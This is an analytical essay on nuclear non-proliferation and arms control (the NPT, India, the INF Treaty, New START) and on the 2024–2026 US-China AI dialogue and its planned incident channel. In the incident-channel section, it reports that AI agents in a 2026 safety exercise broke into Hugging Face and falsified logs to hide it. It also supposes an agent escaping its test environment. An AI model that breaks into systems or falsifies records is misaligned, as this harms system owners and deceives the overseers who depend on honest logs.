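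Historians who reviewed the article in the forum edited by Maddux and Macdonald admired it but had doubts. Leopoldo Nuti of Roma Tre University accepted that the superpowers colluded once they had agreed on a text, but not that trouble with France and China had brought them together. He thought the Soviet Union worried mainly about West Germany, and that the United States changed course because Soviet missiles could now reach American cities, which made stability in Europe urgent. Elisabeth Roehrlich of the University of Vienna asked how earlier cooperation, such as the founding of the IAEA in the 1950s and the 1963 test ban, fitted the article's account.

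Nuti also criticized the theory for dividing the world into nuclear and non-nuclear states and missing the gray areas, where both superpowers often chose to ignore what a state was doing. India is one of his examples, drawn from work by the historian Balazs Szalontai. In 1967 and 1968, India's criticism of the treaty irritated Moscow, mainly because West Germany might copy it. A Soviet diplomat at the UN said that even if India or Pakistan got the bomb, "this would not cause any serious international tension." By the time India tested a nuclear device in 1974, West Germany had accepted the treaty and India was useful against China, so Moscow did not criticize the test.

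This evidence limits the theory without overturning it, because the superpowers could oppose proliferation everywhere and still punish it only where they had nothing more pressing to protect. The scholars also disagree about which outsider alarmed the superpowers most. Miller stresses China's first test, which made American officials fear that one new nuclear state would lead to another. Coe points out that Kennedy began tightening policy in 1961, after France had tested and before China had. Nuti argues that it was West Germany. All three describe rivals who cooperated partly because of a third state's growing power, whereas the usual worry is that a rising power will drive rivals apart.

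### Verdier's model of who is left out

Verdier asks how the founders should treat states that differ greatly in how much they want the bomb, a question that Coe and Vaynman leave mostly open. He assumes that the nuclear powers act as one and that every other state has a single local rival.

Let *z* stand for how intense the rivalry is and *c* for the cost of building a bomb. A state that arms alone gains *z* − *c*, while its unarmed rival loses *z*. If both arm, each has merely paid *c*. The founders offer a reward *a* to a state that joins and threaten a penalty *d* if it stays out. A state that joins while its rival stays out ends up with *a* − *z*, and if it had stayed out too it would have had −*c* − *d*. It therefore joins when *a* is at least *z* − *c* − *d*, and the condition is the same if the rival joins. The more bitter the rivalry, the higher the price of a signature. (The full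 model adds a separate penalty for members that cheat.)

Suppose, for illustration, that *c* is 2, *d* is 1, and the founders value each state's restraint at 5. A state with a rivalry of 4 will join if the treaty gives every member a reward of 1. A state with a rivalry of 6 needs a reward of 3. The founders could raise the treaty's reward to 3, but then they would give more than necessary to every state that would have joined for 1. They do better to offer the reluctant state a private deal worth 2 more, as long as the extra negotiation isn't too burdensome. A state with a rivalry of 9 needs a reward of 6, which is more than its restraint is worth to the founders, so they do better to leave it out and impose the penalty.

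Verdier puts real states in all three positions:

| Cost of compliance | What the founders do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Offer the treaty and nothing more | Sweden, which could have built a bomb quickly but hoped that a great-power agreement would spare it the decision |
| Intermediate | Add private bribes or threats | South Korea, which gave up a French plutonium plant after Washington threatened to cut off reactor fuel and equipment and promised to keep troops there |
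| High | Leave the state out and penalize it | India |

Verdier then tested the model against data on when, if ever, 157 countries ratified the treaty. At any given time, a country with a long-running rivalry was 41 percent less likely to ratify than a similar country without one, and a superpower's promise of defense made ratification 71 percent more likely. Richer countries, which could afford a bomb more easily, were slower to join. Contrary to the model's prediction, members of the Rio Pact, the defense treaty between the United States and Latin America, were 57 percent less likely to ratify, which Verdier admits he cannot readily explain. The total number of treaty members made no noticeable difference, which counts against the hope that a holdout will join simply because everyone else has.

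India fits the third group, but the model oversimplifies its situation. The model assumes that each state has one rival, which the founders can disarm as part of the same deal. India had two, and one was China, whose weapons the founders had recognized in the treaty itself. No reward within the treaty could have changed that, so India may have needed greater concessions than Verdier's founders would consider.

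### India from the 1974 test to the 2008 waiver

India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974 and called the test peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian use. Many expected the test to wreck the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had been in force for only four years.

Instead, several important holdouts ratified. *The Smiling Buddha effect*, an article named after the test's supposed code name, traces the decisions of Italy, Japan and South Korea over the next two years. The test shook the United States and Canada, which threatened to withhold nuclear technology and materials from states that had not ratified. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, had secretly told Japan that the United States did not want it to ratify, so that China would remain unsure of Japan's intentions. After the test, he reversed that position. India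 was outside the treaty, but its test led members to enforce their rules harder, at least against states that depended on them for fuel.

The United States and other exporters also formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on what members may sell and to whom. It soon stopped working because France, West Germany and others wanted to sell plants that the Americans considered dangerous, and the group did not meet for thirteen years. Verdier finds that between 1977 and 1991 states ratified the treaty at about half the rate of the years before and after. Strategic interests also weakened the penalties. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, President Jimmy Carter exempted India from sanctions, and Ronald Reagan kept up military aid to Pakistan. In the model's terms, the penalty for staying out had fallen, and the founders did not raise the reward for joining to compensate.

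In May 1998 India tested five more devices, this time openly as weapons, and Pakistan followed. The United States imposed sanctions on both, and the UN Security Council told them to stop and to join the treaty as non-nuclear states, but neither did. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2001, when it wanted help from the region after the attacks of 11 September, and in 2005 President George W. Bush agreed to seek civilian nuclear trade with India. Nuti cites the Bush deal as a case where an urgent priority overrode non-proliferation. American officials also saw India as a counterweight to China.

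The deal needed the consent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which by then had 45 members and decided by consensus. Its rules allowed nuclear sales to countries other than the five recognized nuclear-weapon states only if they put all their nuclear facilities under inspection. In September 2008, after Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had held out for tighter conditions, the group waived this requirement for India. India kept its weapons and remained outside the treaty. It agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and open only the civilian ones to inspectors, and it repeated its voluntary promise not to test nuclear weapons.

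### China's accession and the price of exclusion

China denounced the NPT in the 1960s on much the same grounds as the test ban. It joined the IAEA in 1984 and the NPT in March 1992. France had announced in 1991 that it would join, which would have left China as the only one of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty. By joining, China gave up the freedom to help other countries get the bomb. This was a real concession, since American officials believed that China had given Pakistan a weapon design in the early 1980s. But China kept its own arsenal and gained a recognized right to it.

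The treaty's terms, rather than the founders' patience, explain why China joined and India has not. China took 24 years to join, but it could do so without giving up a single warhead. India, still outside after more than half a century, would have to dismantle its bombs and enter as a non-nuclear state, as South Africa did. If the founders had set the cut-off at 1 January 1964, China would have faced the same choice as India, and there is little reason to think it would have signed. The founders could hardly move the date later for India's sake, because that would have shown every other state that it could gain nuclear-weapon status by testing a bomb. An amendment would also need the consent of all the nuclear-weapon states in the treaty, which now include China.

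India therefore got its accommodation from the suppliers, who could change the terms of trade without changing its legal status under the treaty. Exclusion had limited India's access to foreign reactors and fuel for 34 years, and by 2008 its power plants were running well below capacity for lack of uranium. Exclusion had also left the treaty's members with no say over India's weapons program, which Pakistan then matched. The waiver created a further problem, because states that had given up the bomb partly for the sake of nuclear trade saw India get the trade and keep the bomb. In Verdier's model, a weaker penalty should tempt others to stay out or leave, but no member left in the following decade to seek India's terms. Most had probably never wanted the bomb enough to spend decades under restrictions for it, which would fit Coe and Vaynman's account of willing compliance.

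The treaty is also better evidence than the test ban that a regime can outlast the balance of power that produced it. After the Cold War ended, countries ratified it at more than twice the earlier rate, and in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. Enforcement has held up less well. Macdonald asked in 2017 whether a rising China would share the Soviet Union's desire to collude with the United States. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote in January 2026 that Russia and China now undermine sanctions they once supported. China does enforce the rule when it suits its interests. Since 2016 it has opposed India's membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, arguing in part that India has not signed the treaty, which China once denounced.

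### A non-proliferation treaty for AI

Some researchers want to copy this arrangement for AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only states with an internationally certified system for regulating frontier AI could import the most advanced chips. Unlike the draft agreements to halt superintelligence, it would let certified states keep building frontier models. Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear goods because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group regulates has 6 to 59.

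Belfield's agreement would avoid part of India's complaint, because a state would qualify by what it does rather than by when it first succeeded. India would still want to know who issues the certificates. The agreement also has technical weaknesses, some of which Belfield names. The case for controlling chips gets much weaker if developers learn to train powerful models with far less computing power or across many scattered sites. A finished model, unlike plutonium, can also be copied.

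The comparison is weakest on collusion between the two leading rivals, which Coe and Vaynman thought essential. Belfield would build on existing American export controls, which are aimed chiefly at China. The United States would be trying to enforce the rule against the country whose help it most needs, while China has strong reason to make its own chips and sell them to anyone else who fails to qualify.

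## The INF and New START treaties and the demand to include China

The founders of the test ban and the NPT stayed in both treaties even as China and India pursued their own nuclear weapons. But two later treaties between Washington and Moscow have ended. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 ended in 2019, and New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. In both cases, American officials complained that the treaty restricted the United States while China built weapons freely.

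### Two reasons for leaving the INF Treaty

Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. It banned nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers, but did not cover missiles on ships, submarines or aircraft. By mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, about two-thirds of them Soviet, and inspections continued until 2001.

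In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and by 2017 American officials said Russia was deploying it. Russia first denied the missile existed, then said its range was 480 kilometers, just inside the limit. NATO allies endorsed the American charge in December 2018.

China was never a party to the INF Treaty. In April 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, told the Senate that China had more than 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles, and that about 95 percent of them would violate the treaty if China belonged to it. China would not join because it would have had to scrap almost all of these missiles, while the United States kept its missiles on ships and aircraft.

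Trump cited both Russia and China when he announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2019. The Obama administration had already known about both problems but stayed in the treaty, hoping that Russia would return to compliance. In 2011, three years before Washington publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, John Bolton, who later became Trump's national security adviser, argued that the United States should either bring more countries into it or abandon it.

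China mattered to some of the decision-makers, but the military argument was weaker than Harris's figures suggest. General Paul Selva, the second-ranking American officer, told senators in July 2017 that the United States could still meet all its current military requirements under the treaty, because missiles fired at targets within the ranges the treaty covered did not have to be launched from the ground.

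Russia's breach probably did more to end the INF Treaty than China's missiles did. It gave Washington legal grounds to leave and won over European allies, who would hardly have given up their own protection over missiles in Asia. China's missiles help explain why Washington did so little to save the treaty once Russia had broken it. The United States first sent a ground-based launcher for missiles of the range the treaty had banned overseas in April 2024, to the Philippines, though it announced plans for Germany that July.

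Countries outside the INF Treaty may also have influenced Moscow. In October 2007 President Vladimir Putin told visiting American officials that Russia would find it hard to stay in the treaty while countries near its borders developed the banned weapons. If he meant it, the treaty's failure to bind other countries gave Russia a motive to cheat, just as it gave the United States a motive to leave.

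### New START and the demand for a third signature

The US and Russian presidents signed New START in 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, according to *Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (Averre, 2026), a set of interviews with negotiators and analysts.

Trump first proposed three-way talks in 2019. Kimball (2026) writes in *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* that as New START neared its original expiry date, Trump's advisers persuaded him to make China part of any new deal. China refused and told the two larger powers to cut their own arsenals further. Russia answered that Britain and France would then have to join too. The attempt failed, and in 2021 President Joe Biden and Putin extended the treaty for five years, the only extension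 it allowed.

New START had begun to break down well before it expired. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in 2023 Putin suspended them and other compliance checks, citing American support for Ukraine. The think tank NIPP (2026) argues that by then the United States had no working treaty left to save, since keeping it would have bound only the American side. Moscow, however, said it was still observing the treaty's numerical limits.

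In September 2025 Putin offered to observe those limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called this a "good idea", but Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Washington never formally replied. In January 2026 Trump told the New York Times that China should be part of a new treaty but he would make a deal with Russia without China. Four weeks later Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that real arms control was impossible without China, because of its "vast and rapidly growing stockpile".

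New START expired on 5 February, and that day Trump rejected Putin's offer and called for a "new, improved and modernized" treaty. The next day Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters. DiNanno also objected that New START left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which it has many more than the United States. He said China had taken advantage of American and Russian restraint to expand "at a historic pace", according to Arab News' *US says new nuclear deal should include China*.

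For the first time in more than half a century, no treaty limited the two largest arsenals, but they did not immediately start to grow. On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did, which he expected for the foreseeable future. This mutual restraint resembles a security regime in Jervis's sense, but it is fragile without inspections. Experts cited in the Cyprus Mail's *Trump rejects Putin offer of one year extension of New START* (2026) say that either country could add hundreds of warheads to its existing missiles within a couple of years.

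### China's reasons for refusing

China's main argument against joining is that its arsenal is much smaller. The Cyprus Mail puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads, against around 4,000 each for the United States and Russia. Some estimates give the two larger powers more than 5,000 each, mainly because they include retired warheads awaiting dismantling. In February 2026, Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, said China would not join disarmament talks "at this stage" because its forces were not on the same scale (Fortune, 2026). China has long held that the United States and Russia have "special and primary responsibilities" to make cuts first.

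This argument weakens as China builds more warheads. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030, though that would still be only about a quarter of the U.S. or Russian stockpile. Chinese officials have not said how small the gap must become before they will negotiate. Trump told Fox News in November that China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China has not published such an offer.

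A second reason is that China fears an American first strike could destroy its ability to retaliate. Kimball attributes China's buildup to this fear. American missile defenses make the fear worse because they might stop the few missiles that survived. Inspections would also be riskier for China than for its rivals, since a small arsenal depends more on an enemy not knowing where the weapons are. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off over inspections is therefore severe for China.

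Even if China were willing to join, the parties would have to agree on its limit. If the treaty set the same ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads for all three countries, China could keep building for years, which is what Washington wants to prevent. If China's ceiling were lower, it would have to accept second rank in a treaty, as Japan did in 1922 and later withdrew. China has proposed instead that the nuclear powers promise one another never to use nuclear weapons first. This promise would not limit anyone's arsenal, and nobody could verify it.

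### The meeting in Shenzhen

In May 2026 Trump said he had received a "very positive response" when he privately raised a three-way cap on warheads with Xi, according to the Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). After their summit on 24 September, the White House said Trump had again called for three-way negotiations, but the Chinese account of the meeting left this out, as the Arms Control Association's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026) notes.

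Trump, Xi and Putin met as planned in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum. It was the first three-way meeting between leaders of the three countries. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) reproduces their joint declaration. Only the last of its four short points concerns nuclear weapons. In it the leaders reaffirmed the 1985 formula that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They set no limits or timetable and did not mention AI.

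Trump told Reuters on the flight home that limits would be "very hard" to negotiate because no country with 4,000 weapons easily gives up half of them. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) harshly criticizes the result. The three countries, with Britain and France, had made the same pledge in 2022, along with a stronger commitment to disarmament. The five have also held formal talks on nuclear matters since 2010, with few results.

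China showed small signs of movement. The Arms Control Association notes that Xi did not repeat, in his published remarks, the demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. *Trump, Putin, and Xi Hold Historic Trilateral Summit on APEC Sidelines* (DeCamp, 2026) quotes a Chinese statement saying that he also called for crisis communication mechanisms among the three countries. But an omission from opening remarks is weak evidence of a policy change, and China has backed out of arms control talks before. It held talks with the United States in November 2023, then declined to continue them because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

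The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the United States, Russia and China start by notifying one another before they launch certain missiles. The United States and Russia already do this, as do Russia and China, but the United States and China have no such arrangement. China voluntarily notified the United States before two missile tests over the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026. Such warnings would make a mistake less likely. They would not require China to give up any weapons, so they would not address Washington's complaint about China's buildup.

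### How a growing outsider reduces the value of a cap

A state that accepts a cap gains from its rival's restraint and loses from its own. If a third state builds up its arsenal outside the agreement, the gain stays the same but the loss grows. Suppose the United States gains 5 from Russian restraint and loses 2 from its own while China's arsenal is small. The cap is then worth 3 to the United States. If China's growth raises the loss to 4, the cap is worth only 1, but the United States should still keep it, because leaving would free Russia too. Leaving is better only if the loss exceeds 5.

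How fast the disadvantage of leaving China out grows depends on what a government thinks its weapons are for. If Washington believes it must match both rivals together, every warhead China deploys adds to the American shortfall. With 1,550 deployed warheads, the United States would face 2,550 if Russia stayed at its limit and China deployed 1,000. If Washington needs only enough surviving weapons to retaliate after an attack, most of that growth matters less, because China would have great difficulty finding American submarines at sea. In 2023, a congressional commission took a view closer to matching. It advised the United States to prepare for simultaneous wars with Russia and China and to plan to put reserve warheads back on its missiles.

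China's growth did not reduce the treaty's value for Russia in the same way, since Moscow has no current quarrel with Beijing. Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired general who handled treaties for the Russian defense ministry, told Averre that New START was "the ideal". He said that if China had to join, so should Britain, France, India and Pakistan. His list may be partly a debating tactic, but China's arsenal is meant to deter India as well as the United States, and India has Pakistan to consider. Each state that joins can ask to include a rival of its own, so the negotiation may never reach a natural end.

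Rubio's condition also let China block an agreement between two other countries by refusing to take part. This was an odd power to give a state that benefited from the old limits. Beijing regretted the treaty's expiry and urged Washington to accept Putin's offer. Washington may have hoped that the prospect of a larger American arsenal would persuade China to negotiate. But the threat was weak, because carrying it out also freed Russia from limits, and Russia's arsenal was more than six times the size of China's. The condition would also have suited officials who wanted no limits, since China's refusal was easy to predict.

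### Could the two-party cap have lasted?

Kimball and other arms control advocates think Washington and Moscow could have kept their limits for years without China. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation called it "foolish and short-sighted" to refuse a replacement with Russia because there was no deal with China. For the near future, the evidence supports them. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar whom the European Council on Foreign Relations cites, notes that China would probably stay below New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it loaded every launcher it has. Putin had also asked for only one year, during which China could not have caught up.

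Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned a Senate committee in February that without limits, if the United States began to expand its deployed force, Russia might add warheads to its missiles faster. The United States would then be worse off against Russia and no better placed to restrain China.

A longer extension would have been harder to justify, because without inspections each side would have trusted the other's numbers less each year, and a cap set in 2010 made no allowance for a second large rival. But these are reasons to restore inspections and, if necessary, raise the cap, not to abandon it. China's growth explains why Washington wanted different terms, but not, by itself, why it refused to keep the old ones for a year while it negotiated.

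The London Naval Treaty of 1930 addressed this problem. Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit their cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy would not accept those limits. The treaty therefore allowed any of the three to exceed its quota if an outsider's shipbuilding threatened its security, and the other two could then raise their quotas in proportion. A similar clause in a successor to New START could tie the American and Russian ceilings to the size of China's arsenal, so that neither country would have to withdraw when that arsenal grew. The two would need to agree on how many weapons China has, which China does not disclose, and Russia would probably want the same right to respond to British and French increases.

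## The United States–China AI talks

China refuses nuclear limits as the weaker power, but it is one of the two leaders in AI. It has discussed AI risks with the United States on and off since 2024. By late November 2026, the two governments had announced a regular dialogue and agreed to open an incident channel, but they had not agreed to limit what either country may build.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

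Officials first met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California that their governments should talk about advanced AI. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, according to Anadolu Agency's *US, Chinese officials meet in Geneva to discuss risks of artificial intelligence* (2024). Yang Tao, the Chinese diplomat in charge of relations with North America, brought officials from the agencies that plan, fund and regulate technology.

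Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while Washington wanted a specialized channel for managing risk. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) summarizes the Chinese foreign ministry's account, in which Chinese officials also used the meeting to take a "firm stance" against American restrictions on their AI sector and to call for the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance.

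Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI* found very limited consensus and no material outcome in the Chinese account of the talks. In August 2024, a Chinese press release indicated that a second round would follow, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024), but the Geneva dialogue did not continue past the Biden administration.

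The main result came from the presidents, Biden and Xi, who affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new dialogue began in 2026, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached by then. They gave up little by affirming it, because neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision, and they arranged no way to check it.

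### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Trump and Xi revived the talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun said afterwards that they had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to AFP's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "protocol" intended mainly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The American company Anthropic had just withheld a model called Mythos from public release because it feared hackers would exploit it.

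Beijing also had motives unrelated to safety. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged that Xi wanted to prolong the trade truce and avoid new tariffs and export controls. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators in turn claimed that the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared it was losing the race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July.

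Trump called fears of AI a "sick conspiracy" intended to help China. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Chinese officials and state-backed media similarly described warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "fearmongering" intended to help the United States.

Preparations still went ahead. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, met China's science minister at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, where both countries signed a set of principles on emerging technologies. Bessent's talks with Chinese officials on the weekend before the 24 September summit in Washington focused on the incident channel. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national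 security.

### Two texts of one agreement

The White House published its version of the outcome late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. Each version has three sentences on AI, and the two passages differ in a few words.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
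| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agree on their "establishment" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one "for AI incidents" |

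The two sides differ most visibly over what to call the technology. The White House wrote that both had agreed on "super intelligence", and Trump announced that Xi seemed to like the term. The Chinese foreign ministry politely declined to adopt it. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", and it went on writing "AI".

The choice of name probably doesn't change what the two sides discuss for now, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Bessent's examples of possible topics included autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Neither requires superintelligence in the strict sense. The name could cause trouble later if negotiators draft a limit on superintelligence proper, because they would need another word for it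 or a careful definition.

Both governments committed to very little. They agreed to "exchange views", a promise that a single conversation would satisfy. They set no date for opening the channel and did not agree to report any particular kind of event. Neither promised to slow AI development, cap the computing power used in training, admit inspectors or keep a dangerous model off the market.

They also disagreed about whether the arrangement should stop at two countries, as Washington wanted, or be a step toward something wider, as Beijing presented it. Kratsios wrote that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and Stan notes that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Three days after the American announcement, Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" toward AI that benefits everyone and repeated that the United Nations should have a central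 role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

### What the incident channel would have to settle

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* gave different answers.

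Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the trigger to be more serious, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She said both leaders should hear quickly if either affected the systems that control nuclear weapons.

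The threshold matters because agents had already broken into other people's systems. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Triolo's rule would have required a call to Beijing after a similar attack on a Chinese platform, while Chan's might not have if no one suffered serious harm.

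Neither government can warn the other about an accident that its own companies have kept secret. Triolo said that both governments would first need to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then need technical staff to run the line between them.

Warning a rival about an AI incident also reveals information to it. If an American agent escapes its test environment, Beijing would learn from an honest report what the agent can do and which safeguards failed. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar dilemma for arms inspections, though with warnings each side decides how much to reveal. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Silence would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing has happened or that one side is hiding an incident.

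### Bessent's speech and the November exchange

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the talks should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries and said their interests would not always coincide.

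Bessent's speech went beyond the September texts in one respect. In a passage quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This would be more useful than a general exchange of views, because better tests would help each government find dangerous behavior in its own models. It would also be more delicate, because anyone who can test whether a model can attack a power grid can also find out which models are good at it.

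According to Bessent, the two countries were still setting up the incident channel, seven weeks after they agreed on it. He said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and VOA had reported that the next round of talks would probably take place around that summit.

It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. The leaders discussed AI on 19 November, which may be what the two governments had in mind. But the Chinese account of the meeting does not mention a session of the dialogue, and neither Trump nor Bessent mentioned one in his reported remarks the next day. Trade officials, by contrast, held the first meeting of a new US-China Board of Trade by video on 13 November. China's commerce ministry then announced it, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. AI officials may have met quietly,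 but a working dialogue would have been an easy success for both governments to announce.

### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

Xinhua published the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), on the day of the meeting. In it, Xi calls on the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep AI under human control. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the foreign ministry recorded Trump's call for cooperation on "super intelligence" but described no specific safety mechanism.

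The US government had not published its own account when the first reports of the meeting appeared, so the American version comes from public remarks by Trump and Bessent, which are hard to reconcile.

On 19 November Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* also quotes him as calling it "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that require care. The same day, the financial news site BigGo Finance published *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The article quotes an NBC interview in which Trump described a vague shared opinion rather than an agreement. He said, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," but added that they "didn't get into the definition".

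Trump went further at the White House on 20 November, saying the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no details or timetable. The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention guardrails, and *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports the idea only as something Trump said.

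The two positions are compatible if Trump objects only to rules that other countries help to write. The phrase "the two of us" and Kratsios's warning about global governance both support that reading. Trump's opposition to "anything to control or stifle" AI fits it less well, since any useful guardrail would control something. His views were also changing. In September he called the danger of an AI takeover a hoax, but before leaving for Shenzhen he told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails, provided they did not put the United States in "a deep second position", as The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reports.

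Bessent made the most specific claim, telling CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving two versions of the agreement. In one, humans are involved in "any military decisions", which would cover a drone's choice of a single target. In the other, "no major military operation" begins without a human being, which would allow the drone to choose its target without a human once a commander had launched the attack.

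The broader version would go considerably further than the Lima statement about nuclear weapons. But no written statement after the talks included the claim, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored. Until Beijing confirms the claim in writing, it is best treated as an American description of a conversation.

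### New chip controls three days before the summit

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. American controls had already limited which chips China could buy. The new rules also covered overseas data centers, where Chinese companies could rent computing power on chips they were not allowed to import.

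China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter. Xi nevertheless greeted Trump at the airport on 18 November, something Ng says Xi had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The two leaders discussed AI for part of their meeting the next day. The meeting ran over into lunch and kept Putin waiting.

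Beijing has not always kept its disputes separate in this way. It broke off nuclear arms control talks with Washington in 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Several reasons could explain why it did not do the same in Shenzhen.

One explanation is that China needed access to Trump to fight the chip controls. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who says "Trump is Xi's best option". She thinks officials in Beijing blame the latest curbs on divisions within the administration, which gives them a reason to stay close to the president. Canceling the meeting would have strengthened the officials who wanted more controls. China was also hosting the APEC summit, and a quarrel would have spoiled it.

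China also had a better way to retaliate than cutting off talks about AI safety. It refines much of the world's supply of several minerals that chipmakers need, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November. Cutting off these minerals would hurt American companies much more than ending the talks would hurt a government that had called fears about AI safety a hoax two months earlier.

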